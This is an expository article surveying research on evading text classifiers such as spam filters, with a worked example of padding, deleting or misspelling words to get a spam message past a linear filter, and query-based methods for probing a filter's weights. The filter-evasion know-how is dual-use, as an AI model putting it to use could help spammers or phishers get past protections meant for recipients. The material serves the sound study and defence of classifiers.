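# The cost and feasibility of altering text to evade a classifier

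## Evading a text filter: the problem and its terms

A text filter is a program that blocks messages it classifies as malicious and delivers those it classifies as legitimate. Spam filters are the most familiar kind. Most of them learn from past mail which words are typical of spam, so a sender whose messages keep landing in the junk folder can respond by misspelling some words, replacing others with synonyms, or padding the message with sentences from ordinary office mail. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this contest as a game between the filter and the sender, with possible gains and losses for each.

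How much a sender loses by altering a message to evade a filter matters to both sides. If the sender can get the message through with little loss, the filter won't protect anyone for long. If every change that works also ruins the message, the filter is effective even though evasion is technically possible. Researchers have therefore tried to measure this loss, mostly with distances such as the l1 distance, which adds up the differences between two lists of words, or edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions between two strings. A computer can calculate either distance instantly, but it cannot so easily calculate what a spammer loses by writing "che4p" instead of "cheap", and much of the literature uses distance as a proxy for the loss.

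### How a linear filter scores a message

The simplest filters reduce a message to a word vector, a list with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. The entry records whether the word occurs (1 or 0) or how often it occurs. Word order disappears, which is why people also call this representation a bag of words. A linear filter holds a weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words in the message, adds a constant (the bias), and flags the message if the total is above zero:

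$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

Here $x_i$ is the entry for word $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is the bias. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) write the same rule with a threshold $T$ in place of the bias, and call the distance between a message's score and the threshold the "gap". For a flagged message, the gap is how far the sender must lower the score.

Take a sender whose message reads "buy cheap pills now at example.com", and a filter with these weights:

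| Word | Weight | In the message? |
|---|---|---|
| buy | 1.0 | yes |
| cheap | 1.5 | yes |
| pills | 3.0 | yes |
| now | 0.5 | yes |
| at, example.com | 0 | yes |
| meeting | −1.5 | no |
| attached | −1.5 | no |
| thanks | −1.0 | no |
| bias | −2.0 | counts for every message |

The words in the message add up to 6.0, the bias takes off 2.0, and the score is 4.0. The filter flags the message.

Real weights come from training. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, show how a naive Bayes filter, the most popular type at the time, arrives at them. The filter estimates the odds that a message is spam, on the "naive" assumption that words occur independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail. Taking logarithms turns the odds into a sum:

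$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(X_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

Words that are more common in spam raise the sum, and words that are more common in legitimate mail lower it. Absent words also contribute terms, but these can be folded into the bias, leaving a single weight per word. If the example's scores were natural log odds with the threshold at even odds, a score of 4.0 would mean odds of about 55 to 1 that the message is spam, and each point the sender removed would divide those odds by about 2.7.

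Dalvi and colleagues derive the threshold from the gains and losses that the filter's owner assigns to each outcome. If a correct verdict scores one point, a missed spam message minus one and a blocked legitimate message minus ten, the filter should flag a message only when the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1. If the penalty for blocking a legitimate message rises to a thousand, the odds must exceed 500 to 1. An owner who takes more care to protect legitimate mail therefore also reduces how much a spammer has to change a message to evade the filter.

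Maximum entropy filters and linear support vector machines are trained differently but also have a weight per word and a threshold. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the decision rule of a linear support vector machine as the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. The vectors are long in practice. The filters that Lowd and Meek trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages had just under 290,000 features, some of them taken from message headers rather than the text.

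A linear filter gives each word a weight, so one can see exactly how each change to a text affects the result. Filters built on large language models have no such word-by-word weights, and *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes their robustness to attack as understudied. The definitions that follow apply to any filter that passes some texts and flags others.

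### Why passing is not enough

Evasion means altering a message so that a filter already in place lets it through. Evasion leaves the filter unchanged, whereas in a poisoning attack the adversary tampers with the data the filter learns from. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports on earlier tests of four types of alteration: tokenization (breaking words up), obfuscation, word addition and word substitution.

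The sender in the example needs a message that gets past the filter and still sells pills. Getting past the filter alone would be easy. An empty message passes with a score of −2.0, and "Thanks, meeting attached" passes by a wider margin, with a score of −6.0.

Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, deal with this by introducing the ideal message, the one the sender would send if there were no filter. By assumption the ideal message achieves the sender's goal, and the sender wants to stray from it as little as possible. Write $x$ for the ideal message, $x'$ for an altered text and $c(x', x)$ for what the sender loses by using $x'$ instead of $x$. The sender's problem is then

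$$\min_{x'} \; c(x', x) \quad \text{over all texts } x' \text{ that the filter passes.}$$

Lowd and Meek call the lowest cost of altering a message to get it past the filter the minimal adversarial cost. It depends on both the filter and the cost function, so nobody can compute it from the filter's weights alone, and changing the cost function can make the same filter much harder or easier to evade. This matters to defenders because they use the number to choose between filters. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020), for instance, averages the minimal cost over many malicious messages, treats the average as a measure of security, and selects the filter's vocabulary partly to raise it.

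A sender may give up on evading a filter if even the lowest-cost alteration costs too much. Li and Vorobeychik give the sender a cost budget, and if the best text found exceeds it, the sender sends the ideal message unaltered. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the sender alters a message only if the cost is below the gain from getting it delivered. In their experiments, a delivered spam message was worth 20 units and adding or replacing a word cost one, so the sender could change about 20 words before the cost outweighed the gain. These figures, like most budgets in this literature, were simulation settings rather than data from real spammers.

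Researchers also have to guess the ideal message, because they don't have the spammer's first draft. Li and Vorobeychik treat each spam message in their data as the ideal one, reasoning that it reveals what its sender prefers. That would be safe if the sender had written it with no filter in mind, but Lowd and Meek, who worked with mail from 2004, relay an observation that many spam messages already contained random words. The sender would willingly drop this padding, but a cost function that starts from the padded message counts removing it as a loss.

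In another version of the problem, the sender wants a margin of safety. Biggio and colleagues point out that if a message only just passes, the filter's owner can catch it by making the threshold slightly stricter. Their adversary therefore pushes the score as low as possible within the limits on changing the message. Those limits now account for the cost, which the sender no longer minimises.

### Four things that "cost" can mean

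The formula asks for a single number, but the people who write it down have had at least four different losses in mind.

One meaning of cost is the labour of editing, since somebody has to write the new text or the program that produces it. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the word this way. If a filter ignores words typical of legitimate mail, spammers can no longer get past it by adding those words, which was their easiest trick, and they "must now exert more effort" to write spam that is really new. This meaning also covers producing and delivering the messages. When spammers turned their text into pictures in 2006, the messages took longer to generate and used more bandwidth, which Biggio and colleagues mention as one possible reason why image spam later declined. The editing labour per message is small in a large mailing, because a program written once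 can misspell "pills" a million times.

If altering a message makes it less effective with recipients, that loss recurs with every copy sent. Lowd and Meek describe the ideal message as the one that makes the best sales pitch. Each departure from it makes the pitch a little worse, and losing the product's name does the most damage. In their example that name is "pills", which also carries the largest weight in the filter. This is hardly a coincidence, since filters learn to recognize words that recur in spam, and these include the words spammers need to make their pitch.

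A sender usually cannot inspect a filter's weights and has to find out what passes by sending test messages, or queries. Li and Vorobeychik limit these with a budget separate from the cost of the final text, and they note that a query may mean sending out a real batch of mail. Whether testing is worthwhile depends on how much the sender stands to gain. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts.

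Some queries carry more risk for the attacker than others. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note that a flagged query can lead to throttling or a suspended account, and that standard attacks make a great many of them. They designed attacks that make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though some need far more queries in total. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues in response that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. This is awkward for a spammer, who would naturally start testing with a message that the filter already flags.

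Models usually assign infinite cost to changes that the sender will not or cannot make. Dalvi and colleagues consider a model in which every change costs either one unit or infinity. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) allows an infinite weight on any feature that the sender insists on keeping, and a weight of zero on any feature the sender does not care about. In the example, "example.com" is the payload, the part that has to survive for the message to serve any purpose. The sender could delete it but will not, because the sender needs people to visit the site. Other changes are impossible because no text that the sender can write and deliver would produce the changed word vector. Ruling out both kinds of change leaves a smaller set of texts over which the sender can minimise cost.

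Whether a change is difficult or impossible can also depend on how long it takes. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) studied phishing websites, not message text, and based the cost of each change on how long it takes to have an effect. A change the operator can make within a day costs one unit, while one that takes weeks, such as building up a site's traffic, costs four. They cite evidence that the median campaign lasts less than 21 hours, so a change that takes a month is effectively impossible for an operator on that schedule. In the stricter of their two sets of costs, the largest upgrades of this sort have infinite cost.

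Most cost functions combine these meanings without distinguishing them. Lowd and Meek attach a weight to each feature and explain that some features may be "more important or more expensive than others". Importance concerns effectiveness and expense concerns labour, and the two can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. Deleting "pills" takes a second but ruins the sales pitch, while rewriting the whole message as a friendly note that ends in the same offer takes an afternoon but may sell better. A single number per word can match only one of these rankings, so when a paper reports that evasion "costs" twelve, the reader has to work out what was measured.

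### Why text is not like an image

Much of the theory of evasion treats a feature as a real number that the adversary can change by any amount. Allagan and colleagues complain that this assumption is mathematically convenient but hides the fact that real edits to a website are discrete. Images nearly fit the assumption. A pixel's brightness is stored as a whole number, but the steps are so fine that an attacker can shift thousands of pixels slightly without visibly changing the picture. A researcher can then limit the change to an invisible size and not worry about whether the picture still serves its purpose.

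A sender can only add or remove whole words, so word counts change in whole steps. This remains a constraint when a filter rescales the counts into fractions, and it changes the problem even for a linear filter. Lowd and Meek note that with real-valued features, the lowest-cost evasion alters only the feature with the most weight for its cost, by exactly the amount needed to close the gap. In the example, deleting "pills" takes 3.0 off the score and leaves 1.0, so the filter still flags the message. The sender cannot reduce "pills" any further and must instead find a combination of changes that works.

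Text also has no change small enough to ignore. The nearest thing is a look-alike character, such as the digit 1 in place of the letter l. A hurried reader may take "pi11s" for "pills", but a filter that works with whole words treats it as a different word. In the word vector, the entry for "pills" drops from 1 to 0, and the entry for "pi11s", if the vocabulary has one, goes from 0 to 1. That is as large a change as replacing "pills" with "bicycles".

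## The l1 cost and other norms on word features

A word can only be added or removed whole, so the sender in the example needs a set of changes that together lower the score by at least 4.0, and wants the set with the lowest total cost. Dalvi and colleagues turned this into an optimisation problem by assigning a cost to every possible change. Changing feature $i$ from its present value $x_i$ to another value $v$ costs $W_i(x_i, v)$, leaving it alone costs nothing, and the cost of an altered message is the sum of the costs of its changes. Each change also lowers the filter's log odds by an amount written here as $g_i(v)$.

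### Choosing the cheapest set of changes

Let $\delta_{i,v}$ be a switch that equals 1 if the sender makes the change and 0 otherwise. The sender's problem is then

$$\min \sum_i \sum_v W_i(x_i, v)\,\delta_{i,v} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \sum_v g_i(v)\,\delta_{i,v} \ge \text{gap}(x), \qquad \sum_v \delta_{i,v} \le 1 \text{ for each } i.$$

The first constraint ensures that the message passes the filter, and the second prevents a feature from taking two new values at once. This is an integer linear programme, because its sums are linear and its variables can only be 0 or 1. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the message's minimum cost camouflage.

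Suppose every deletion and every addition costs one unit. Deleting "pills" lowers the example's score by 3.0. Deleting "cheap" or "buy", or adding "meeting", "attached" or "thanks", then removes at least the remaining 1.0, so the minimum cost is 2. Deleting "pills" and "cheap", for example, leaves "buy now at example.com", with a score of −0.5. Every evasion at this minimum cost deletes "pills", the one word that tells the reader what is for sale, because the next two largest changes together lower the score by only 3.0.

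Now suppose that the filter and the ideal message stay the same, but deleting "pills" costs 10, deleting any other word costs 2 and adding a word costs 1. Deleting "pills" and "cheap" now costs 12. The lowest-cost evasion is to keep the whole pitch and add "meeting", "attached" and "thanks", for a total of 3. This brings the score to exactly zero, which passes because the filter flags only scores above zero.

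With unit costs, the sender can find the minimum by making the changes with the largest effect on the score first, until they close the gap. This kind of shortcut can fail when costs are unequal. Suppose the weight of "thanks" were −0.9 instead of −1.0, so that the three additions fall 0.1 short. A sender who always picks the change with the largest effect per unit of cost will add all three words and then delete "cheap", for a total cost of 5. Deleting "cheap" and adding only "meeting" and "attached" also works and costs 4.

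The knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag with the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit, has the same difficulty. Dalvi and colleagues point out that any knapsack problem can be rewritten as a camouflage problem, so camouflage is NP-hard. A method that solved every camouflage problem quickly would also solve every knapsack problem quickly, and nobody knows of a method that does.

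In practice the problem is more manageable than that sounds. Dalvi and colleagues round the log odds to whole steps and build up the answer from smaller problems, a technique called dynamic programming. Let $F(i, w)$ be the lowest cost of taking $w$ steps off the score using only the first $i$ words. For a filter that records only whether a word is present, with $a_i$ as the price of changing word $i$ and $g_i$ as its effect in steps,

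$$F(i, w) = \min\big(F(i-1, w),\; a_i + F(i-1, w - g_i)\big).$$

The first option leaves word $i$ unchanged. The second adds the cost of changing it and reduces the gap that changes to the other words must close. The cost is zero once no gap remains, and infinite if a gap remains but no words are left.

In the example, with steps of 0.5, the gap is 8 steps. Using the second set of costs, consider "thanks" last, which is worth 2 steps. Without it, the other words can close the gap at a cost of 4 (delete "cheap", add "meeting" and "attached"). Including "thanks" costs 1 and leaves 6 steps, which "meeting" and "attached" cover for 2 more, so the minimum is 3, as before. A vocabulary of a thousand words would give about 8,000 of these small problems, compared with $2^{1000}$ possible sets of changes. Smaller steps make the answer more precise but the calculation slower.

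With unit prices, no change in the example lowers the score by more than 3.0 per unit of cost. A sender who gains only one unit from delivery can't make up a gap of 4.0 without spending more than that, so they send the ideal message unchanged. Dalvi and colleagues use this test to discard hopeless cases early, without further calculation.

### Spam experiments with assumed prices

Dalvi and colleagues used two collections of email to test what such a sender could do to a naive Bayes filter. One, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. They split it into ten parts and tested each part on a filter trained on the other nine. They gave the simulated sender three different sets of costs for altering a message, and a delivered spam message was worth 20 units under each. The table gives the results with a penalty of ten for blocking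 a legitimate message.

| Scenario | Permitted changes | Price | Most the sender can change | Spam missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | – | – | 94 | – |
| Add words | add words not yet in the message | 1 per word | 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add length | add words not yet in the message | 0.1 per character | 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
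| Synonyms | replace a word with a synonym from the WordNet database | 1 per replacement | 20 words | 408 | 164 |

In the last column, the filter accounts for the sender's best response when it judges a message. This requires knowing the sender's costs and the value of a delivered message. Dalvi and colleagues assume that both sides know these. They admit this is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess.

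Adding at most 20 words got every spam message in the collection past the ordinary filter. That limit depends on the assumed costs. If each word had cost two units, the same sender could have added only ten. The collection may also have made padding unusually easy, because all its legitimate mail came from one specialised list whose vocabulary rarely appears in spam.

The first two cost functions differ more than their results suggest. "Meeting" and "attached" have the same weight in the example's filter, so at one unit per word a sender has no reason to choose between them. At 0.1 per character, "meeting" costs 0.7 and "attached" 0.8, so the sender adds "meeting" first. For the per-character cost, Dalvi and colleagues had in mind a sender who pays for each bit transmitted. Unequal word costs also bring back the knapsack problem. The simulated sender took about half a second per message to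 find the best padding with per-character costs, but less than five milliseconds when every word cost the same, because it could then take the best words in order.

For the synonym scenario, Dalvi and colleagues changed the features as well as the costs. The filter has one feature for each position in the message, and the feature's value is the word in that position. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" changes one feature and costs one unit. In a word vector, the same edit changes two features, one for each word. The cost of an edit therefore depends on how the researcher represents the text, even if the cost per change is the same.

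### The weighted l1 cost

Lowd and Meek use a simpler rule, which later papers have largely adopted. Each word has a weight $a_i$, greater than zero, and the cost of an altered text $x'$ is

$$c(x', x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x'_i - x_i|.$$

This is the weighted l1 cost, which Lowd and Meek call a linear cost function. The product's name would get a larger weight than most other words because losing it would do the most damage. The second set of word costs in the example fits this form, with a weight of 10 for "pills", 2 for the other words in the message and 1 for words not in it.

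The l1 cost cannot set a separate cost for every possible change to a word, because each word has one weight for both additions and deletions, and the cost grows in proportion to the size of the change. This makes no difference for a filter that records only whether a word is present, since each word can then change in only one way. But if the filter counts words and a message contains "cheap" once, adding a second "cheap" must cost the same as deleting the first, even though the addition only repeats the claim and the deletion removes it.

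Both rules also add up the costs of individual changes as though the changes were independent, but in a real message they interact. Deleting "buy" from "buy cheap pills now at example.com" does little harm, because "cheap pills now" still makes the offer. If the sender has already deleted "cheap" and "pills", deleting "buy" leaves "now at example.com", which gives nobody a reason to visit the site. An additive cost assigns the same value to deleting "buy" in both cases.

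*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* gives two reasons for using the weighted l1 cost: it depends on how far each feature moves, and its weights can reflect that adversaries care about some features more than others. The paper also calls the l1 norm a natural measure of edit distance for spam.

The weights make the cost a plausible measure of lost effectiveness, but researchers rarely use them when they test real filters. Lowd and Meek counted one unit for every word the sender added or obfuscated. Zhang and colleagues also counted changed words in their spam experiments. In both tests, losing "pills" counts the same as losing "now", so the results show how many words a sender has to change but not how much less effective the message becomes. Researchers probably leave the weights out because nobody has a good way to set them. They would have to know how many buyers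 a spammer loses by dropping a particular word.

If features could take any real value, the lowest-cost evasion would change only one of them, which in the example with unit costs is "pills". The sender needs to lower the score by 4.0 and each unit of "pills" adds 3.0, so the entry has to fall by 4/3, from 1 to −1/3. This would cost 1.33, less than the true minimum of 2, but a word can't appear in a text −1/3 times.

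Keeping every entry between 0 and 1 helps a little. The best solution is then to delete "pills" and either delete two thirds of "cheap" or add two thirds of "meeting", at a cost of 1.67. Nobody can send that message either, but its cost is a lower bound. When each change costs one, real messages cost a whole number of units, so any message that gets past the filter must cost at least 2.

### What the other norms charge for

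The l1 cost belongs to a family of measures called norms, each of which reduces a list of changes to one number for its overall size. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* gives the general weighted form:

$$\left(\sum_i a_i\,|x'_i - x_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p$ to 1 gives the l1 cost. Setting it to 2, with all weights equal to one, gives l2, the straight-line distance. As $p$ grows without limit, the largest change outweighs all the others, and the cost approaches the l-infinity norm, which *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) describes as "the maximum change in any dimension". The l0 cost counts how many entries differ. It is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same, but researchers usually list it with the others.

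The differences are clear when a filter counts words. Suppose the filter in the example adds a word's weight each time the word occurs. One sender passes by adding "meeting" three times, for a score of −0.5. Another passes by adding "meeting", "attached" and "thanks" once each, for a score of 0.

| Cost (all weights one) | "meeting" three times | three different words once each |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 1 | 3 |
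| l1 | 3 | 3 |
| l2 | 3 | 1.73 |
| l-infinity | 3 | 1 |

A large change to one word feature has a smaller l0 norm than small changes to several features that add up to the same amount. It has larger l2 and l-infinity norms, and the same l1 norm. None of these norms is based on which message a recipient would rather read.

Squaring the changes, as l2 does, makes one large change expensive and many small ones cheap. If entries could be any real number, the cheapest evasion under l2 would therefore alter every word that has a weight. Zhang and colleagues give the formula for a linear filter. The sender subtracts from the ideal message the vector

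$$\text{score}(x)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2},$$

where the denominator is the sum of the squared weights. In the example that sum is 18, so each entry moves by 4/18 of its weight, in the direction that lowers the score. The smallest possible distance is 4 divided by the square root of 18, or 0.94. Under l-infinity only the largest change counts, so the sender may as well move every word by the same amount. The absolute weights add up to 10, and moving each entry by 0.4 closes the gap.

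| Word | Ideal message | Cheapest under l1 | Cheapest under l2 | Cheapest under l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| cheap | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| pills | 1 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| now | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.6 |
| meeting | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| attached | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| thanks | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| Cost | – | 1.33 | 0.94 | 0.4 |

Rounding these entries to whole words does not make the attack work. The l1 and l2 solutions both round to the message without "pills", which has a score of 1.0 and doesn't pass. The l-infinity solution rounds back to the ideal message because no entry has moved as far as one half. Shifting every pixel slightly is a workable attack on an image, but rounding removes such small shifts from a word vector.

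Zhang and colleagues deal with this by searching among permitted values. They try changes to the features with the most influence on the score, one at a time, and keep the change that helps most. They tested this on spam, using a collection of about 75,000 emails from 2007. To keep the computation manageable, they reduced the filter's vocabulary from more than 20,000 words to 500, and they let the simulated sender change up to 20 of those.

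Their filter recorded only whether each word was present or absent, so most of the differences between the norms disappear. Every change has size 1, so l0 and l1 with unit weights both equal the number of changed words. This count is called the Hamming distance, and Zhang and colleagues consider it meaningful for spam because it is easy to interpret. The l2 distance is the square root of this count, so all three norms rank the available texts in the same order. For a fixed set of weights, the general formula also gives the same ranking for any finite $p$, because raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing.

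Although l1 and l2 rank altered messages in the same order, a limit of 2 permits two changed words under l1 but four under l2. The l-infinity norm does not share this ranking. It is 1 as soon as a single word changes and stays at 1 if the sender rewrites the entire message. With such a filter, an l-infinity limit either forbids every change or permits every text, so it cannot describe a sender who wants to stay close to the ideal message.

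### Sparse and dense attacks

Researchers call an attack sparse if it changes a few features a lot, and dense if it changes many features slightly. Zhang and colleagues recommend l1 as the cost for an adversary who finds sparse attacks more convenient, and l2 otherwise. In the standard model, an adversary can change every feature at will, at a cost proportional to the size of the attack. But a spammer also needs the message to remain effective, and *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (2018) argues that changing only a few features could achieve this.

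The argument has some merit, since a message that keeps most of its words is more likely to make sense. But a sparse attack can still remove words the message needs. Deleting "pills" and "cheap" is as sparse as deleting "buy" and "now", but it damages the offer far more.

The choice of norm also matters to defenders, because it determines which filter looks hardest to evade. If cost is measured by l1 and features can be any real number, the minimum cost is the gap divided by the largest filter weight, so a defender wants to avoid large weights. If cost is measured by l-infinity, the minimum cost is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights, so the defender wants to keep that sum small, for example by giving most words no weight.

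*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for linear classifiers of images. Maximising robustness to l-infinity attacks leads to sparse weights, but a dense model can be close to the best available against l2 attacks.

Three versions of the example's filter show the conflict. All three give the ideal message a score of 4.0. The first is the original. The second spreads the same total weight of 10 evenly over the seven words, with a suitable bias. The third has a weight of 6.0 on "pills", zero on every other word, and a bias of −2.0. Weight evenness, an earlier security measure that Zhang and colleagues describe, ranges from 0 when one word has all the weight to 1 when every word has the same weight.

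| Filter | Weight evenness | Fewest words to change | Lowest l-infinity cost (fractions allowed) | Lowest cost if deleting "pills" costs 10, other deletions 2, additions 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 2 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Evenly spread | 1.00 | 3 | 0.40 | 3 |
| "pills" only | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 10 |

If the cost is the number of changed words, the evenly spread filter is the hardest to evade and the one that checks only for "pills" is the easiest. The "pills" filter becomes the hardest to evade under the l-infinity cost, or when changes to different words are weighted unequally, because padding no longer helps and the sender has to remove the word that matters most.

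This is relevant to a disagreement over how to train filters. Training usually includes a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. An l1 regulariser penalises the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many of them to zero. *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* concludes that l1 regularisers are the best defence against sparse attacks. The argument for spreading weight evenly across words supports the opposite conclusion, because a filter that relies on a few words fails once the sender changes them.

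The last column suggests how both could be right. If every word is equally hard to change, even weights are better. If the words that keep their weight are ones the sender needs, sparse weights are better, but only until the sender disguises those words with spellings that readers still understand, such as "pi11s". Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, report from tests on spam and malicious PDF files that the right regulariser can drastically improve a linear filter's security, and that the right choice depends on the kind of attack.

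### Norms on word embeddings

Many neural network filters turn each word into an embedding instead of working from word counts. An embedding is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that the network learns from how people use the word, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar lists. Researchers can apply the same norms to the difference between the embeddings of two texts, but the result no longer measures how many words the sender has changed.

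If each word in a six-word message has an embedding of 300 numbers, the message is a list of 1,800 numbers. Replacing one word can change 300 of them, so an l0 cost of 300 may mean a single edit. The l2 distance depends on where the model places the old and new words. "Cheap" and "expensive" appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings may be close together, although swapping them would defeat the purpose of a sales message. A misspelling that any reader would understand may be much farther from the original word, or the model may have no embedding for it.

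*Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* (2022) points out that limiting changes in the embedding space does not guarantee that readers won't notice the change in the words. The same warning applies to cosine similarity, another possible measure the paper mentions, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

The problem of fractions also arises with embeddings. A small step away from the embedding of "cheap" usually lands at a point that belongs to no word, so the sender has to choose an actual word, whose embedding may be some distance away. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) concludes that the l0, l2 and l-infinity measures common in work on images "cannot be directly applied to texts".

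The scale of these distances also depends on the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (2024) investigates how much change an attack needs in embeddings with different numbers of dimensions. For example, if two words differ by 0.1 in every dimension, the l2 distance between them is 1.0 with 100 dimensions and 2.0 with 400. A limit of 1.5 would let the sender swap the two words in the smaller model but not in the larger one, even though readers would see the same change in the text.

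## The work of finding a cheap evasion

The calculations so far apply only if the sender can read the filter's weights, which Lowd and Meek call unrealistic. A spammer can instead open an account with the mail provider, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. Even if two small changes would get a message past the filter, this is of little use to a sender who would need a million tests to find them.

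In Lowd and Meek's framework, the sender starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes, and can submit any other text to see whether it passes. The sender also knows the cost function, so can calculate a text's cost without querying the filter. Since the exact minimum may be too hard to find, the sender can settle for a text that passes and costs at most $k$ times the minimal adversarial cost. If the minimum is two changed words and $k$ is 2, any passing text with up to four changed words is acceptable.

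The search counts as efficient if the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. For $n$ features, growth proportional to $n^2$ or $n^3$ qualifies, but doubling with each extra feature does not.

No method is efficient against every filter. Lowd and Meek imagine a filter that passes exactly two messages. A sender who starts with the higher-cost message can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying every combination of words. The difficulty also depends on the cost function. If all texts cost the same, the passing message that the sender already has is as good as any other, so no search is needed. Linear filters are easier to search because a given word moves the score by the same amount whatever else the message contains.

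### Measuring the weights of a linear filter

If features can take any real value, the sender can measure the filter's weights one by one. In the example, the sender gradually changes "buy cheap pills now at example.com" into "Thanks, meeting attached". Deleting "buy" and "cheap" leaves the message above the threshold, and then deleting "pills" takes it below. This tells the sender that "pills" has a positive weight, and the sender can adjust the amount of "pills" until the message is almost exactly on the threshold.

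The sender then removes one more unit of "pills", which leaves the message below the threshold by the weight of that unit. Next, the sender adds "buy" until the filter flags the message. This takes three units, so "buy" must have a third of the weight of "pills". "Cheap" takes two units, so it must have half the weight. Each measurement is a binary search, in which every query halves the range of possible answers, so even a precise measurement takes few queries per word.

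The sender then picks the word with the most weight per unit of cost and changes it in the ideal message until the filter passes the message. Lowd and Meek prove that, for any weighted l1 cost, this costs at most $1 + \epsilon$ times the minimum, where the sender can choose any $\epsilon$ above zero. But in the example, "pills" still appears −1/3 times in the resulting message.

### Searching with whole words

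If the filter records only whether a word is present, the sender can't make gradual changes by varying how often the word appears. Lowd and Meek show that it can then be hard even to tell whether a word matters, that is, whether adding or removing it would change the verdict on at least one message.

Suppose a filter has four words with weights 3, 5, 8 and 0.5, and flags any message that totals more than 11. The first three weights are whole numbers, so the fourth word can change the verdict only if the other words in the message total exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. If the threshold were 12, the fourth word would never matter, because no combination of the others totals 12. With hundreds of words, finding a combination with an exact total is hard even for someone who knows the weights, because this is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete and has no known fast solution.

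The sender can find an evasion that needs few changes without working out how the classifier treats every word. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from a message that already passes the classifier and lists all its differences from the message the sender would ideally send. It undoes these changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes. It then tries to replace any two remaining changes with a single new one, and repeats both steps until neither reduces the number of changes.

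In the example, "Thanks, meeting attached" differs from the ideal message by nine changes: six deleted words and three added ones. The sender can restore all six deleted words, which brings the score to exactly zero. Removing any of the three added words would then make the filter flag the message, so three changes remain after nine queries. The sender next removes "meeting" and "attached" together and tries deleting one word of the ideal message instead. Deleting "buy" or "cheap" is not enough, but deleting "pills" is. On the twelfth query, the sender finds "buy cheap now at example.com thanks", which has two changes, the fewest possible, but no longer names the product for sale.

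Lowd and Meek prove that when every change costs the same, the algorithm always finds an evasion that costs at most twice the minimum. So if the best evasion needs $m$ changes and the current text has more than $2m$, the algorithm will keep reducing the number, even if the two have no changes in common.

- The best evasion closes the gap with $m$ changes, so at least one of them closes $1/m$ of the gap or more.
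- Since the sender can't undo any change in the current text, leaving one out must leave part of the gap open. At least $2m$ changes remain, and together they close less than the whole gap.
- Divide $2m$ of these into $m$ pairs. At least one pair closes less than $1/m$ of the gap, so the sender can replace it with the strong change from the best evasion.

The algorithm would find this replacement, so it cannot stop while the text has more than $2m$ changes. If the two texts share some changes, the same argument applies to the changes they don't share.

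The proof works only if all changes cost the same, since otherwise replacing two changes with one may not lower the total cost. With the earlier costs of 10 for deleting "pills" and 1 for adding a word, the last step in the example would raise the total from 3 to 11. Lowd and Meek offer no guarantee for the more realistic case of whole words with unequal costs.

### Finding evasions for Hotmail spam

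Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on their two Hotmail filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy. Few senders could guess all of the nearly 290,000 features, so the simulated sender worked from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random English words. They ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list, starting each time from one spam message and one legitimate message.

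Two shortcuts also make the search faster. A text with 40 changes contains 780 possible pairs, but the sender only has to divide the changes into 20 pairs and test those, because at least one of them must be average or worse. The algorithm records failed changes and never tests them again.

| Word list | Filter | Median cost (words) | Highest cost | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Highest number of queries |
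|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | naive Bayes | 23 | 723 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | maximum entropy | 10 | 49 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
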